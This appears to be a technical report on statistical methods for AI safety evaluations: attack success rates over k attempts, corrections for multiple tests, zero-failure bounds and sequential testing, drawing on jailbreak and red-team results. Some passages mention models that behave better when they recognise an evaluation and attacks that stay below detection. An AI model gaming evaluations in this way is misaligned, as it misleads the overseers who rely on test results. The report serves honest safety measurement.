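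Recent reports explain these choices more often. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses pass@1, averaged over three attempts, for a test of attacks on web applications. OpenAI gives two reasons: its internal experts consider these vulnerabilities fairly easy to find, so OpenAI is more interested in how consistently the model finds them, and a model that needs few attempts may evade systems that look for repeated attacks. Its later card for GPT-6 Astra uses the worst attempt to measure resistance to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it avoids unsafe help in all n attacks, and plots the result against n. This measure is equivalent to pass^k, though the card does not use that name.

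Other scores look comparable but use different values of k. ExploitBench tests how far a model can get in turning known browser flaws into working attacks, and both Anthropic and OpenAI publish a "Cap" percentage for it. OpenAI counts every capability the model showed in any of five attempts, but Anthropic counts only those shown in a random three of its five, so the same model would tend to score higher by OpenAI's method. Anthropic could have averaged over all ten possible sets of three, as the unbiased estimator does.

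Reports also describe a scenario as solved "at least once" without giving the number of attempts. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, gives the model's average success rate on long attack scenarios as 59%. It also says the model solved 9 of 10 scenarios at least once, but doesn't give the number of attempts per scenario. On Irregular's shorter challenges, GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 at least once. OpenAI's July card says that the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 22, even though Irregular's averages favour the newer model in all three categories. The older model may have had more attempts or better luck, or the test may have changed, but the published figures aren't enough to tell which.

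Two attack success rates may not be comparable even when both reports state the same number of attempts, k. Anthropic and OpenAI both tested GPT-5.6 Sol with Gray Swan's attacks and gave the attacker 15 attempts. Anthropic reported a success rate of 20.0%, and OpenAI reported 27.0%. OpenAI used a larger set of 1,810 attacks, including some from a later competition.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* uses a different k. Its headline figures on chemical and biological misuse give the chance that a model's safeguards break in one attempt. For Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, the chemical figure is 5.7%. A person trying to misuse the model can usually reword a request and try again. With 15 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds could be from 5.7% to 59%, depending on how the model's weaknesses are distributed.

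### A stated best-of-k and an undisclosed best run

Pass@k deliberately counts the best attempt at each task, and those attempts can come from different runs, whereas the cherry-picking described in the previous section selects one complete run. In the worked example, the best of ten complete runs scores 72.8% on average, but the chance of at least one safe attempt in ten (pass@10) is nearly 100%.

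Whether a number is accurate depends on what the report says it measures. Mythos Preview's 71% on the industrial control test is a fair estimate of what an attacker with three attempts could do if the report labels it pass@3, but if the report calls it the model's success rate, it is more than double the correct figure of 30%. Reporting a best run without disclosing that it is the best misleads in the same way, because readers will take it for a typical run.

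To report a best-of-k score honestly, a team needs to state k, count all the attempts, and pick the best one by a method the actor in question could also use. If evaluators use an answer key to pick the best of ten biology answers, the result measures what someone who already has the key could achieve. The team should choose k before it sees the results, since otherwise it can publish whichever score from pass@1 to pass@30 suits it.

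The best and the average can also rank models differently. Anthropic's card includes AISI's results on a simulated network called "Doing Life", which takes 23 steps to complete. Opus 5 reached step 22, further than any earlier model, but completed fewer steps on average than Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview. The average matters more than the best result if an attacker gets only one chance, but less if the attacker can keep restarting.

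### How many attempts are realistic?

A large k can overstate the danger. Anthropic describes its 200-attempt tests as a "deliberately permissive threat model", because real attackers usually can't practise on the exact system they want to attack, and each failed attempt makes detection more likely. As k grows, pass@k also approaches 100% for any attack with a fixed chance of success, however small, so strong and weak defences get nearly the same score when k is large enough.

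Scoring errors also accumulate. OpenAI points out in its July card that when an attacker has a large budget, both the model and the grader have to withstand every attempt. If a grader wrongly marks 1% of safe responses as unsafe, a perfectly safe model will appear to fail at least once in 50 attempts on 39% of items. Someone should therefore check the successful attacks by hand before a report relies on a large k.

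But choosing a small k means assuming that attackers give up quickly, which is hard to justify when software can make the attempts for them. The quality of the attacks also matters, because repeating a weak attack many times may reveal less than trying a good one once. When CAISI and AISI developed new attacks for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the success rate on tasks they had not used in development rose from 11% for the strongest existing attack to 81% for the strongest new one.

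A safety report would do better to publish a curve of pass@k against k, along with the resources each attempt takes. Suppose an attack always succeeds against model A on 10% of scenarios and never on the rest, while each attempt against model B has a 5% chance of success on every scenario. A looks twice as vulnerable as B at k = 1, but by k = 10 B has reached 40% while A is still at 10%. Reporting only one value of k would hide this reversal. Readers can use the resource figures to decide which part of the curve matters, since an attacker might easily send a thousand short messages but be unable to run a thousand network attacks that take hours each.

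Detection also helps to determine a realistic k. Suppose an attack works 3% of the time, and each failure carries a 10% chance that the defender notices and blocks the attacker for good. The attacker's chance of succeeding before being blocked is

0.03/(0.03 + 0.97 × 0.10) = 24%

which is close to the pass@10 of 26%. If the defender blocked only one failure in a hundred, the chance would be 76%, and pass@10 would be far too reassuring. A developer that justifies a small k by pointing to its monitoring should therefore publish evidence of how often the monitoring catches failed attempts.

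OpenAI already publishes parts of such a curve. Its July card plots several hacking scores against the amount of text the model generates, and its GPT-6 Astra card shows prompt-injection results for 1, 10 and 15 attempts. Sometimes the curve is flat and the choice of k hardly matters. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs against AISI's simulated network, so the estimates of pass@1, pass@12 and pass^12 are all 100%.

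## How should a report correct for testing many things at once?

A safety report usually covers many kinds of behaviour. When the team in the worked example updates its model, it might sort the 500 tasks into 20 categories of 25, such as medical records, payroll and email, and compare the new version with the old one in each. Every comparison gives a *p-value*, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two versions were equally safe. By convention, a difference is *significant* if its p-value is 0.05 or lower.

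If the update changed nothing, each test has a 5% chance of a false finding. Across 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Making more attempts doesn't lower this figure, because the 5% applies at any sample size.

### Three corrections applied to the same p-values

A correction lowers the threshold a p-value must fall below to count as significant. It applies to a *family of comparisons*, the set of tests over which the team wants to control false findings. The example that follows uses a family of only six categories to keep the arithmetic short.

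| Category | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical records | 0.003 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| Payroll | 0.009 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| Customer data | 0.026 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| Email | 0.031 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| Source code | 0.047 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| Calendar | 0.410 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

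Without any correction, five of the six differences are significant.

The Bonferroni method divides 0.05 by the number of tests and uses the result as the threshold for every p-value. With six tests, the threshold is 0.0083, and only the p-value for medical records meets it. The method controls the *family-wise error rate*, the chance of at least one false finding among all the tests. Each test of an unchanged category has a 0.83% chance of a false finding, so the chance of at least one across the six tests is at most six times that, or 5%, whether or not the tests are independent.

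Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee and can find more. FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), guidance from the US medicines regulator, sets out the steps:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/6. If it is lower, that difference is significant.
3. Compare the next with 0.05/5, the one after that with 0.05/4, and so on.
4. Stop at the first p-value that misses its limit. That difference and all those with larger p-values are not significant.

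Medical records and payroll qualify, and the procedure stops at customer data. To see why the looser limits are safe, suppose four of the six categories are truly unchanged. When the procedure reaches the first of these four, at least four tests remain, so the limit is at most 0.05/4. A false finding therefore requires the smallest of the four p-values to fall below 0.05/4, and by Bonferroni's argument the chance of that is at most 5%.

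*Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) proposed controlling a different error, the *false discovery rate*. This is the expected share of false findings among all findings, counted as zero when there are none. The procedure gives the i-th smallest of m p-values a limit of 0.05 × i/m, then checks them from the largest down until one meets its limit. Calendar and source code miss their limits but email meets its limit, so email and every category with a smaller p-value are significant. That includes customer data, even though its p-value of 0.026 is above its limit of 0.025.

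The same six p-values yield one, two or four findings, depending on the method. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which yields four, has a weaker guarantee: it limits false findings to an average of at most 5% of all findings, but allows a higher chance of at least one false finding. Benjamini and Hochberg proved this guarantee for independent tests, and it also holds for some common kinds of positive correlation. Bonferroni and Holm require no assumption about how the tests are related.

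### Which comparisons belong to the family

If the team reported only the first three rows of the table, a reader using Holm's procedure would apply limits of 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05 and find all three differences significant. With all six rows included, only two differences are significant. The unreported comparisons gave the team extra chances to find a small p-value, so they belong in the family even though nobody outside the team saw them.

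A reader who knows only how many tests are missing can still correct safely by treating each missing p-value as 1, though this may discard some real findings. Without that number, the reader can't correct at all.

A ranking implicitly compares every pair of models in it. The case study in *evalci* reanalyses published MMLU scores for nine models, which form 36 pairs. It highlights only the eight pairs of neighbours in the ranking, but the software applies Holm's procedure to all 36. After this correction, three of the eight gaps were not significant, including the 0.8-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. By a rough calculation, each of the three would have an uncorrected p-value of about 0.02 or 0.03, so a report that presented only one of them could have called it significant. The analysis couldn't pair the models' answers question by question because only overall scores were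 public. A paired test might have found more significant differences.

Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, had the individual answers. In a simulation of four equally good models on 400 shared questions, the six uncorrected comparisons produced at least one false finding 19% of the time. The Bonferroni method reduced this to 4%. Six independent uncorrected tests would produce at least one false finding 26% of the time. The simulated rate was lower because false findings tend to occur together in comparisons that share a model.

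Mandujano Reyes then compared six real models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly without correction, and three still did after either Bonferroni or Holm correction. The Benjamini–Hochberg limits would keep all five. For one of the three pairs, the p-value was just under the Bonferroni limit of 0.0033 in a paired test but just over it, at 0.0034, in a mixed model. A ranking that relies on that pair's difference would therefore depend on which of these two reasonable analyses the evaluator chose.

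An *omnibus test* is a single test of whether any of the models differ at all, so it needs no correction. For these six models, it found clear evidence of a difference (p = 0.0005). But it doesn't identify which models differ, and Mandujano Reyes recommends following it with corrected pairwise comparisons.

The right family of tests also depends on the claim. Before looking at any p-values, Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, defines one family for claims about neighbours in a ranking and another for claims about all pairs. For ten models, these families contain nine and 45 comparisons. A larger family requires more data, because the number of questions needed for an 80% chance of detecting a given gap is proportional to (z + 0.84)². The value of z is 1.96 for a single test and 3.23 for a Bonferroni correction over 40 tests, so the correction multiplies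 the number of questions needed by 2.1. Among 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard, 11 had gaps too small for the benchmark to detect reliably without the correction, and 14 had gaps too small with it.

Some analyses can be left out of the family of tests being corrected. According to *Points to Consider on Multiplicity Issues in Clinical Trials* (2002), from the European medicines regulator EMEA, extra tests make false findings more likely only if someone can choose the most favourable result. A team can average ten reruns of one comparison with new sampling seeds, which leaves no favourable result to pick. The variants in a specification curve also need no correction if the team named its main analysis in advance and uses the others only to check it.

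### Why "no significant difference" is not evidence of safety

An update may be unsafe even if the corrected tests find no category that got worse, because small tests can miss real harm. With one attempt per task, the paired standard error for a category of 25 tasks is √(2 × 0.17/25), or 11.7 percentage points. If the update lowered the true safe rate in that category by 10 points, an uncorrected test would detect the change only about 14% of the time. A Bonferroni correction over 20 categories would reduce false alarms, but it would also lower that detection rate to less than 2%.

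The same mistake is possible outside safety testing. *ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots offer useful help that users haven't asked for, and compared 16 models' scores with their results on six standard benchmarks. For help offered after a task was finished, none of the six correlations was significant after a Holm correction over 36 tests. That doesn't show that the abilities are unrelated, since the six correlations averaged 0.51, with a 95% interval from 0.29 to 0.71. The paper also compared that average directly with the 0.83 average among the standard benchmarks. The interval for the difference excluded zero, which is better evidence for a weak link.

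A *non-inferiority test* reverses the burden of proof. The team first sets a margin ε, the largest decline it would accept. It starts from the assumption that the decline is at least that large, and drops the assumption only if the data contradict it. If D is the observed change in the safe rate and SE its standard error, the category passes at the 5% level when

D − 1.645 × SE ≥ −ε

A rule that releases the update unless a test detects harm requires D + 1.645 × SE ≥ −ε. It differs from the non-inferiority test only in the plus sign, which makes it easier to pass when the data are noisier. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, work through a case with a true decline of 20 points, a margin of 5 and a standard error of 10. This rule releases the update 56% of the time, while the non-inferiority test releases it 0.08%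 of the time.

They also simulated an update with 32 categories, one of which had declined by 0.2 points more than the margin. The update passed a Bonferroni-corrected search for harm in 99.7% of trials, compared with 2.6% for non-inferiority tests. The 99.7% is partly due to the decline being so close to the margin. But with a single category the figure was 92.7%, so correcting for more categories made the harmful update more likely to pass.

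Non-inferiority tests need much more data. With a margin of 5 points and a standard error of 11.7, the new version would have to score 14 points higher than the old one to pass. For an unchanged category to pass 90% of the time, the team would need about 1,165 attempts per version, or 47 on each of the 25 tasks. The team would also need more tasks unless the same tasks are hard for both versions.

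An *equivalence test* sets a margin in both directions, which suits cases where any change would be a problem. For example, a new version of a model that grades responses could raise or lower everyone's scores. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) registered such a test before comparing old and new versions of models that grade essays. None of the five updates passed. In four, the agreement statistic had clearly changed. It rose from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5, for instance, and fell from 4.5 to 4.6. The fifth result was inconclusive because the interval included zero but extended beyond the margin. In an ordinary test, that result would count as "no significant difference".

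The margin has to be chosen before the results are known, since anyone who has seen the intervals can pick a margin wide enough to contain them. *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on the internal activity of tool-using models, found that five differences all lay within 7 points of zero. A reviewer suggested the 7-point margin after the main results were known, so the paper labels the finding exploratory and doesn't treat a 7-point difference as negligible.

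Even a margin set in advance can be misused over time. If each update may lower the safe rate by up to 5 points from the last one, four updates could lower it by 20 without any of them failing. Zhang, Wu and Qian suggest comparing every release with one fixed reference model, or tracking the total decline against a limit. A model can also pass by being no worse than an unsafe predecessor, so a team claiming that a category is acceptable should test the safe rate against an absolute minimum.

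### When every category has to pass

A developer that claims all 20 categories are acceptable doesn't need to correct for running 20 tests. If one category is in fact unacceptable, the developer can make this false claim only if that category passes its own test, and the chance of that is at most 5%. Requiring the other 19 categories to pass too cannot raise that chance. This is true however many categories there are and however they are correlated.

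Requiring every category to pass raises the chance of rejecting a good model. If each of 20 acceptable categories has a 90% chance of passing and the tests are independent, the chance that all 20 pass is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Positive correlation between the tests would raise that figure. To get a 90% chance that all 20 pass, each needs a 99.5% chance, which takes about 2,400 attempts per version in each category of the worked example, roughly twice as many as before. Relaxing the limits would require fewer attempts, but the FDA rejects that option for drugs that must succeed on two measures, because it weakens the evidence for each one.

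Zhang, Wu and Qian ran into this problem with small networks that recognise handwritten digits. They required an update's accuracy on each digit to be no more than 3 points below the old model's, but had only 35 to 37 test images per digit. All the updates they proposed failed, including some from a training run that raised average accuracy. Their test uses a bound that makes few assumptions, and with 36 images it allows for an error of about 41 points, so an update would have had to beat the old model by 38 points on every digit. That is impossible when the old model is about 95% accurate. The experiment confirms that the procedure falls back on the old model, but it doesn't show that the updates were harmful.

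The exemption covers categories within one version of the model. If a developer tests many versions and releases any that passes, each test is another chance for a bad version to pass by luck. In another simulation by Zhang, Wu and Qian, all 100 candidate updates were slightly worse than the margin allowed. Testing each at the 5% level led to a harmful release 97.5% of the time, and dividing the 5% by 100 reduced this to 3.0%. Retesting a failed model after repairing it is also a new attempt, and requires new data or a plan for repeated testing made in advance.

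The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is a poor fit for a safety case that relies on every category being acceptable, because one unacceptable category makes the claim false. If the procedure certified 20 categories as acceptable, its guarantee would allow one of them, on average, to be unacceptable. That may be tolerable in a list of leads for further study.

### Can strict correction hide real harm?

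A developer that has to prove harm before acting on it benefits from a large family. With all 20 categories in the family, the Bonferroni limit is 0.0025, and even the medical records result (p = 0.003) would no longer be significant. The developer could get the same effect by adding a dozen categories that nobody expected to change.

Strict correction can hide important effects even when nobody intends it to. Benjamini and Hochberg re-examined 15 comparisons of patients' later outcomes from a trial of two heart attack treatments. The difference in deaths had a p-value of 0.0095, which was above the Bonferroni limit of 0.0033 but below the Benjamini–Hochberg limit of 0.0133. The effect was a benefit, but the arithmetic would be the same for a harm.

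The EMEA calls correction "counterproductive" when many tests are used to flag possible risks. It adds that a substantial difference in harmful effects should raise concern whatever its p-value. Benda (2017), in *Regulatory issues with multiplicity*, repeats the advice on flagging and treats showing that harm is absent as a different kind of conclusion. The FDA asks for correction when a trial formally tests safety outcomes. These positions are compatible because a flag leads to further investigation, while a formal test supports a conclusion.

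An evaluation team can use both standards by screening leniently first and then confirming strictly. Suppose three of the 20 categories truly got worse, each by twice the standard error of its test. A single round with a Bonferroni correction would detect each decline only 21% of the time. If the team instead flags every category with a one-sided p-value below 0.10, it catches each real decline 76% of the time, along with one or two false alarms. It can then run a second round on the four or so flagged categories, with the same total number of tasks, all new, and correct only for the flagged categories. Overall, this confirms each real decline about 75% of the time and keeps the chance of any false finding below 5%. Combining both rounds into one strict test of all 20 categories would detect each decline only 51% of the time.

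Screening still misses about one real decline in four here, so the absence of a flag does not show that a category is safe. Before release, each category also needs its own non-inferiority test, which blocks the update if there is too little data.

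## What does an evaluation with no failures show?

Suppose the team in the worked example retrains its model until unsafe behaviour becomes rare. It then tries the model once on each of 100 new tasks and sees no failures. The observed failure rate is 0%, and the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the model is certain never to fail. A model that fails in 1% of attempts would complete 100 tasks without a failure 37% of the time.

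### The zero-failure bound

If the true failure rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of n attempts without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If 100 attempts produce no failures, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 2.95%. A model with a higher failure rate would get through 100 attempts without a failure less than 5% of the time. For n attempts, the bound is the failure rate p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the bound is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. A two-sided 95% interval leaves only 2.5% above its upper end, so its upper bound is about 3.7/n.

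In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies the bound to AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful prompts. If a model gives no harmful responses to them, the 95% bound on its harm rate is 0.57%, or about one in 174. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes 2,995 prompts with no harmful responses, and ruling out 0.01% takes about ten times as many. A model with a harm rate of 0.1% would give no harmful responses to AdvBench 59% of the time.

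When every attempt succeeds, the same formula gives a lower bound on the success rate. For GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs against AISI's simulated network, it is 78%. A claim about several kinds of failure needs a wider bound. If none of 20 kinds has occurred, a simple valid upper bound on the probability of each is ln(20/0.05)/n, or about 6/n (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026, *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*).

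Ordinary testing cannot measure how often the rarest failures occur. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) estimates probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion from a model's internal activity instead of waiting for the event to happen. The paper tests this method on models with one to four layers, and the event is only that a particular token ranks first, which is far simpler than an agent deleting a database.

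A result with no failures also applies only to the configuration tested. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, sampled responses to one fixed prompt and found no harmful ones at a temperature of 0.7, but four at 1.0. They also developed a search that steers the model towards harmful responses and adds up the model's probabilities for those it finds. The sum is a lower bound on the true probability of a harmful response to that prompt, so the search can show that failures are possible even when random sampling finds none.

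The test prompts may also differ from the prompts real users write. Kaur found that prompts from AdvBench and a similar benchmark were about three times as similar to one another as to 9,089 real user queries. Those queries came from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't show how well the benchmarks represent real attacks.

### How much a clean result should change belief

An upper bound is not the probability that a model is safe. To get from a clean result to a change in belief, Kaur compares two hypotheses: an elevated harm rate p₁ and an acceptable rate p₀, set at half of p₁. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the result under the elevated rate divided by its probability under the acceptable one. For n clean attempts, it is

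Λ = [(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]ⁿ

Multiplying the prior odds of an elevated rate by Λ gives the new odds. Suppose the odds are even before a test of 520 prompts. If the elevated rate is 1% and the other rate is 0.5%, a test with no failures gives Λ = 0.07 and lowers the probability of the elevated rate from 50% to 7%. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, Λ is 0.77 and the probability falls only to 44%.

One failure in 520 attempts can be reassuring. We would expect about five failures at a rate of 1% and between two and three at 0.5%, so a single failure lowers the probability of the elevated rate from 50% to 13%. With the rarer pair of rates, one failure raises that probability to 61%. In both cases, the failure disproves the claim that the model never does harm, a claim that no number of clean attempts could have proved.

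Kaur derives the amount of evidence needed from the harm each kind of error would do. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as harmful as an unnecessary delay, and the odds start out even, Λ has to fall to 0.01. That takes 915 prompts without a failure if the elevated rate is 1%, and 9,204 if it is 0.1%.

These figures depend on which two rates the evaluator compares. The 520 prompts distinguish 1% from 0.5% (Λ of about 1/14) much better than they distinguish 0.1% from 0.05%. A developer could make the same result with no failures look weak or strong by choosing the rates afterwards, so the developer should fix both rates before the test.

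### What counts as one trial

The formulas for the bound and for Λ multiply one factor per attempt, which is correct only if the attempts are independent. Benchmarks often contain many variants of a few templates, so the design effect described earlier applies. If AdvBench's prompts came in groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they would carry about as much information as 153 independent prompts, and the bound would rise from 0.57% to about 1.9%. Kaur treats this adjustment as a rough guide and recommends a statistical model of the groups for the published figure.

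Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 as an example of an evaluation where it is unclear what counts as a trial. The company sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. If each prompt is a trial, the failure rate is four in 328, with an interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive individual responses, and the card does not state how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

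When an attacker learns from each reply, the whole campaign counts as one trial, however many messages it contains. One such campaign can still provide as much evidence as thousands of fixed prompts. If it would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time, a campaign that fails to break the model has a Λ of 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. Matching that at a harm rate of 0.1% would take about 4,400 clean prompts.

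Kaur suggests estimating the 90% by running the same campaign on a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. Few laboratories publish such a check. Even with one, if the model under test behaves better when it recognises an evaluation, the reference model's 90% is too high for it, and a result with no failures is weaker evidence than the formula implies.

### Repeating the test until it comes out clean

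A tester who is allowed to rerun the evaluation can usually get a batch with no failures. If the true failure rate is 1%, a batch of 100 trials has no failures 37% of the time, and at least one of five such batches has no failures 90% of the time (1 − 0.63⁵).

The clean batch gives an upper bound of 2.95% on the failure rate, which is true of this model but would be false for a model with a failure rate of 3%. A single batch from that second model is clean about 5% of the time, as the 95% guarantee allows. But a tester who can run five batches has a 22% chance of getting at least one clean batch, and a tester with no limit is certain to get one eventually, after 21 batches on average.

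Suppose the team's five batches gave 2, 1, 1, 1 and 0 failures. If the team reported only the last batch, it could write that it saw no failures, and the upper bound on the failure rate would be 2.95%. The complete record has five failures in 500 attempts, which gives an exact bound of about 2.1%. This is the failure rate at which the chance of seeing five or fewer failures in 500 attempts falls to 5%.

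The complete record contradicts the claim that no failures were seen, but it supports a tighter upper limit on the failure rate because 500 attempts provide more information than 100. The pooled upper bound would stay below 2.95% with up to eight failures in the 500. The record also gives a lower bound of about 0.4%, so it doesn't support the claim that failures are vanishingly rare.

Pooling is right only if all five batches tested the same configuration. If the team repaired the model after the fourth batch, the earlier failures belong to the old version, and 0 in 100 is the correct record for the new one. But that record is only weak evidence that the repair worked. If the old failure rate was 1% and the repair did nothing, the next batch would still have a 37% chance of showing no failures. It would take 299 attempts without a failure to bring that chance below 5%.

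### Bounds that allow for stopping early

The pooled bound of 2.1% treats 500 as fixed in advance, but the team stopped there because the fifth batch was clean. This stopping rule favours records that end with a clean batch. For a model with a failure rate of 3% and a limit of five batches, the pooled bound falls below the true rate about 8% of the time. That is well below the 22% from reporting only the clean batch, but above the nominal 5%.

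A team that wrote down its stopping rule could calculate an exact bound for that rule. Without a written rule, nobody can know whether a failure in the fifth batch would have led to a sixth. Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, call this repeated checking "peeking". Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, also explain that ordinary intervals are not valid under repeated checking, and use a *confidence sequence* instead. This is a series of intervals, one after each attempt, with a 95% chance that every one of them contains the true rate. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) explains that this guarantee is equivalent to having an interval that stays valid whenever the team stops, for whatever reason.

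If the team plans five checks, it can divide the 5% error equally among them, with 1% for each. Five failures in 500 then give a bound of about 2.6%. *Exact Methods for Multistage Estimation of a Binomial Proportion* (2013) describes exact limits of this type.

A team with no plan can use a method from the statistician Herbert Robbins, which *Likelihood, Replicability and Robbins' Confidence Sequences* (2020) describes for failure rates. The team calculates the probability of the record under each candidate rate. It rules out a rate if the average probability over all rates from 0% to 100% is at least 20 times larger. For n attempts the average is 1/(n + 1), so with five failures in 500 attempts, the team keeps each rate that gives this result a probability above 0.05/501. Those rates run from 0.09% to 3.8%. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) gives a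 one-sided version for when only the upper limit matters.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) uses a simpler construction that spreads the allowed error probability over every possible sample size. It works for any score between 0 and 1, but its intervals are far too wide here because it doesn't account for how little scores vary when failures are rare.

| Method | When the team may stop | Upper bound |
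|---|---|---|
| Exact bound, last batch only (0 in 100) | After one batch, planned in advance | 2.95% |
| Exact bound, all batches (5 in 500) | After 500 attempts, planned in advance | 2.1% |
| Exact bound with 1% error per check | After any of five planned checks | 2.6% |
| Robbins' method | At any time | 3.8% |
| Error spread over all sample sizes | At any time | 13.9% |

A team that only has to show that the failure rate is below a set limit can establish a bound lower than 3.8%. Suppose the limit is 3% and the team hopes the true rate is about 1%. It starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 0.99/0.97 after each safe attempt and by 0.01/0.03 after each failure. The score is the probability of the observed results if the failure rate is 1%, divided by their probability if it is 3%.

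If the true rate is exactly 3%, the average multiplier is

0.97 × (0.99/0.97) + 0.03 × (0.01/0.03) = 1

The score therefore averages 1 however long the test continues. Because it can't be negative, it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. If the chance were higher, a team that stopped at 20 would have an average score above 1. A team that certifies the model as soon as the score reaches 20 has at most a 5% chance of certifying one whose true rate is 3% or more.

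With no failures, the team needs 147 attempts to certify, compared with 99 if it had fixed the number in advance. Each failure adds about 54 attempts. In the example, the score is 13 after the fourth batch and passes 20 within the first 21 attempts of the fifth. The team can therefore certify a rate below 3% despite the five failures and the unplanned stop, but only if it chose the 3% and the 1% before testing began.

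*agent-risk* (2026) applies this test to the harm rate of AI agents. The test protects against false certification if an unsafe agent's chance of causing harm never drops below the limit in any episode, whatever happened in earlier ones, so the episodes need not be independent. An agent that behaves well only while it suspects it is being tested would break that condition.

Stopping early can also save money. Arviv and colleagues applied batch-by-batch testing to 206 models that handle images and text, and cut the cost by 80% when they stopped at a margin of 2.5 points. But their method relies on a bell-curve approximation, so it is a poor choice for tests with few or no failures.

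### Exact and Bayesian intervals for small evaluations

The standard error in the opening example was zero because the usual formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which averages of large samples roughly follow a bell curve. This approximation is poor even with one failure in 100, where the usual 95% interval runs from −1% to 3% and the exact interval runs from 0.03% to 5.4%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, checked how often different 95% intervals contained the true accuracy in simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They drew the true accuracies evenly from 0% to 100%. The usual interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. Intervals from resampling the data also fell short of 95%. The Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian interval came close to 95%, while the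 exact interval was wider than necessary.

The Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution that describes belief about the failure rate before the test. If all rates are equally likely under the prior, the updated distribution after x failures in n attempts is Beta(1 + x, 1 + n − x). After 100 attempts with no failures, there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 2.92%, the same figure the zero-failure formula gives for 101 attempts. The prior matters most when there are few or no failures. Another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, puts more weight on rates near 0% and 100%, and lowers the limit to 1.9% with the same data.

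Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval over the exact one. This is good advice for ordinary accuracy scores, but few of the simulated models in their main experiment had failure rates near 1%, which are often the rates that matter for safety claims. For a claim based on zero failures, the exact bound is safer. When 100 attempts produce no failures, the one-sided 95% Wilson limit is 2.6%, but a model with a 2.7% failure rate would pass all 100 attempts 6.5% of the time, more than the 5% that a 95% limit should allow.

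Bayesian and sequential methods also treat early stopping differently. The Bayesian limit for five failures in 500 is about 2.1% whether or not the team planned to stop there, because the stopping rule does not change how probable the observed marks are at any given failure rate. Many Bayesians consider this an advantage because two teams with identical records reach identical conclusions. But a regulator may want to limit how often a developer can obtain a false certificate by choosing when to stop, and the Bayesian interval doesn't guarantee such a limit. In the example with a true rate of 3%, it would be wrong about 8% of the time, about as often as the pooled exact bound. Both methods require the complete record, including the batches with failures.

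### Long agent tasks

Some dangerous tasks take an agent many steps, such as setting up its own servers and acquiring money. Complete successes are rare and full runs are expensive, so evaluators sometimes divide the task into milestones and start the agent from a prepared state at each one. Phuong and colleagues did this in 2024 with two Gemini 1.0 models. On a task with four milestones, both models failed all ten of their unaided runs at every milestone.

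*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines what such a record implies about an agent that can keep trying. Let p₁ to p₄ be the chances of passing each milestone in one try. The 40 failures, ten at each milestone, have probability [(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)]¹⁰. The 97.5% confidence set contains every combination of p₁ to p₄ for which this probability is at least 2.5%. Within that set, the chance of passing all four milestones in a row is highest when p₁ to p₄ are equal. Each is then 1 − 0.025^(1/40), or 8.8%, and the chance of passing all four is 0.088⁴, or about 0.006%.

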